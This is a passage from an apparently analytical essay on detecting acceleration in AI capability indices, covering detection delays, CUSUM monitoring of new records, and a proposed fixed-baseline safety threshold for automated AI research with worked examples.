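σ·√12 / (h·m^(3/2))

Setting the change in slope, Δ, equal to two standard errors and solving for m gives

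m ≈ (48σ² / (h²Δ²))^(1/3)

Because m is cubed, even a few extra records improve the estimate a great deal. The table assumes that records are 0.135 years (about seven weeks) apart, close to the recent pace of ECI records.

| Change in slope | Δ, points per year | σ, points | Records needed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling from 15 points a year | 15 | 1.5 | 3 | 5 months |
| Same, with noisier scores | 15 | 3 | 5 | 8 months |
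| The bend of April 2024 | 7.1 | 1.5 | 5 | 8 months |
| Increase of 40% from 14 points a year | 5.6 | 1.5 | 6 | 9 months |

By this estimate, an analyst could have noticed the 2024 bend around December of that year if the old slope had been well known, but it wasn't. If the industry's pace had doubled in October 2025, the change should have been visible in the public index by spring 2026. It still wasn't visible in September, which is real evidence against a doubling. A 40% increase at the same time would have been close to the limit of detection.

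These delays are only a guide. When the true change Δ equals two standard errors, the estimated change has only an even chance of reaching two standard errors. Raising that chance to 80% lengthens the delay from five months to six. If the date of the break is known and the new line has to start where the old one ended, the 48 in the formula becomes 12 and the delay falls from five months to three. Lasting shocks would require a different calculation.

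The formula also helps to explain the simulations. The delay grows with σ^(2/3), so eight times the noise should make it four times as long, almost exactly the 4.1 that Ho and colleagues found. The formula doesn't explain why the size of the acceleration made so little difference in their simulations, since a fourfold acceleration should take about half as long to detect as a doubling. Their shorter delay for a doubling is probably due in part to the false alarms they accepted. Requiring one standard error instead of two cuts the delay from five months to three, but raises the chance of a false alarm at each test from about 2% to 16%.

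### Monitoring each new record

Repeating a break test after every release raises the chance of a false alarm. With seven independent tests a year at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 30%. This problem arises in practice, since Anthropic recalculates its slope ratio for new models.

Factories have long faced the same problem when they check a production line for drift. A common solution is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954. The analyst fixes a baseline trend and calculates how far each new score lies above it, in standard deviations (z). The running total is

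S_new = max(0, S_old + z − k)

The allowance k, often 0.5, stops ordinary scatter from building up in the total S, which can't fall below zero. S triggers an alarm when it exceeds a limit H, often 4 or 5. Small excesses that are too weak to matter individually can add up to an alarm, and the effect of a single fluke fades.

The table shows S for three kinds of change, with k = 0.5 and no noise. One standard deviation is 1.5 points and records are seven weeks apart.

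| New record | Slope doubles from 15 | Lasting jump of 3 points | One score 3 points too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Second | 3.1 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Third | 6.6 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

With H at 4, the first two changes both trigger an alarm at the third record, after about five months. CUSUM therefore detects a lasting change quickly but doesn't identify its type. To do that, the analyst has to look at the residuals.

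With independent normal errors, an H of 4 gives a false alarm about once every 340 records, which is more than 40 years at the recent pace. An H of 2 would detect the doubling at the second record but would give a false alarm about every five years. Positively correlated errors make false alarms more frequent. If most shocks are permanent, the analyst should apply the method to the gains between records instead of the record values.

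The ECI would not have triggered an alarm by September 2026. The next seven records were at most 1.4 points above the Theil–Sen line through the first six records from reasoning models. Even if all seven had been that far above the line, S would have reached only 3.0, and GPT-6 Astra would have lowered S slightly.

CUSUM can miss a slowdown in a frontier series if it updates only when a model sets a new record, because records stop arriving when progress slows. To detect the slowdown, an analyst would have to monitor all leading models or check the frontier at fixed dates.

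### Thresholds with a fixed baseline

CUSUM depends on a fixed baseline, because one that moves forward with the data can hide a very large acceleration. If the rate of progress rises by half every year, its ratio to the previous year's rate is always 1.5, but its ratio to the first year's rate grows from 1.5 to 2.25 to 3.4.

For this reason, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, propose that companies fix the baseline period in advance. Their paper, from July 2026, looks for a single rule that could cover the thresholds for automated AI research at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A company would cross it if AI made progress at least five times as fast as the baseline for at least three months:

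(C_new − C_old) / (t_new − t_old) ≥ 5·r₀, with t_new − t_old of at least three months

C is the ECI score of one of the company's own frontier models, t is its release date, and r₀ is the baseline slope. The factor of five comes from OpenAI's framework, which refers to a generation of improvement taking a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic's threshold is twice the normal pace for a year. Anterola and colleagues point out that both produce the same amount of extra progress. Five times the normal pace for a quarter of a year adds (5 − 1) × 0.25 = 1 extra year of progress, and twice the pace for a year adds (2 − 1) × 1 = 1.

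They tried the rule on Claude Mythos Preview, using scores read off Anthropic's chart. It scored 161, and Claude Opus 4.5, released 134 days earlier, scored 145, so the rate of improvement was 43.6 points a year. The baseline was the slope between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 16.4 points a year. The ratio is 2.7, well below the threshold of five. It rises to 3.3 when measured from Opus 4.6, but that model came out only two months before Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview would have needed a score of about 175 to cross the threshold when measured from Opus 4.5.

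This rule would rarely give a false alarm. If each score has an error of 1.5 points, a rate measured over three months has a standard error of about 8.5 points a year, or half the baseline slope. For a company still on its old trend, the measured rate would have to be nearly eight standard errors too high to reach a ratio of five.

However, the rule misses the case Anthropic's threshold describes. A company that doubled its pace and kept it doubled for ten years would have a ratio of 2 throughout and never cross the rule's threshold. The two thresholds correspond to the same amount of extra progress, each over its own period, but they detect different accelerations. A rule that counted the extra progress directly and triggered at one year's worth would detect both kinds.

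Fixing the baseline also requires choosing a period for it. Anterola and colleagues suggest either 2018 to 2024 or 2024 alone, and acknowledge that the second may give a steeper baseline. The difference could be large, since five times the slope of Epoch's hinge fit is 42 points a year before April 2024 and 77 after it. Epoch's extended index starts in December 2021, so it can't be used for a baseline from 2018.

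Companies could avoid crossing the threshold by delaying a release, since a longer interval lowers the measured rate. Anterola and colleagues would therefore prefer to use the date when a model became available inside the company, but outsiders could verify that date only through audits.
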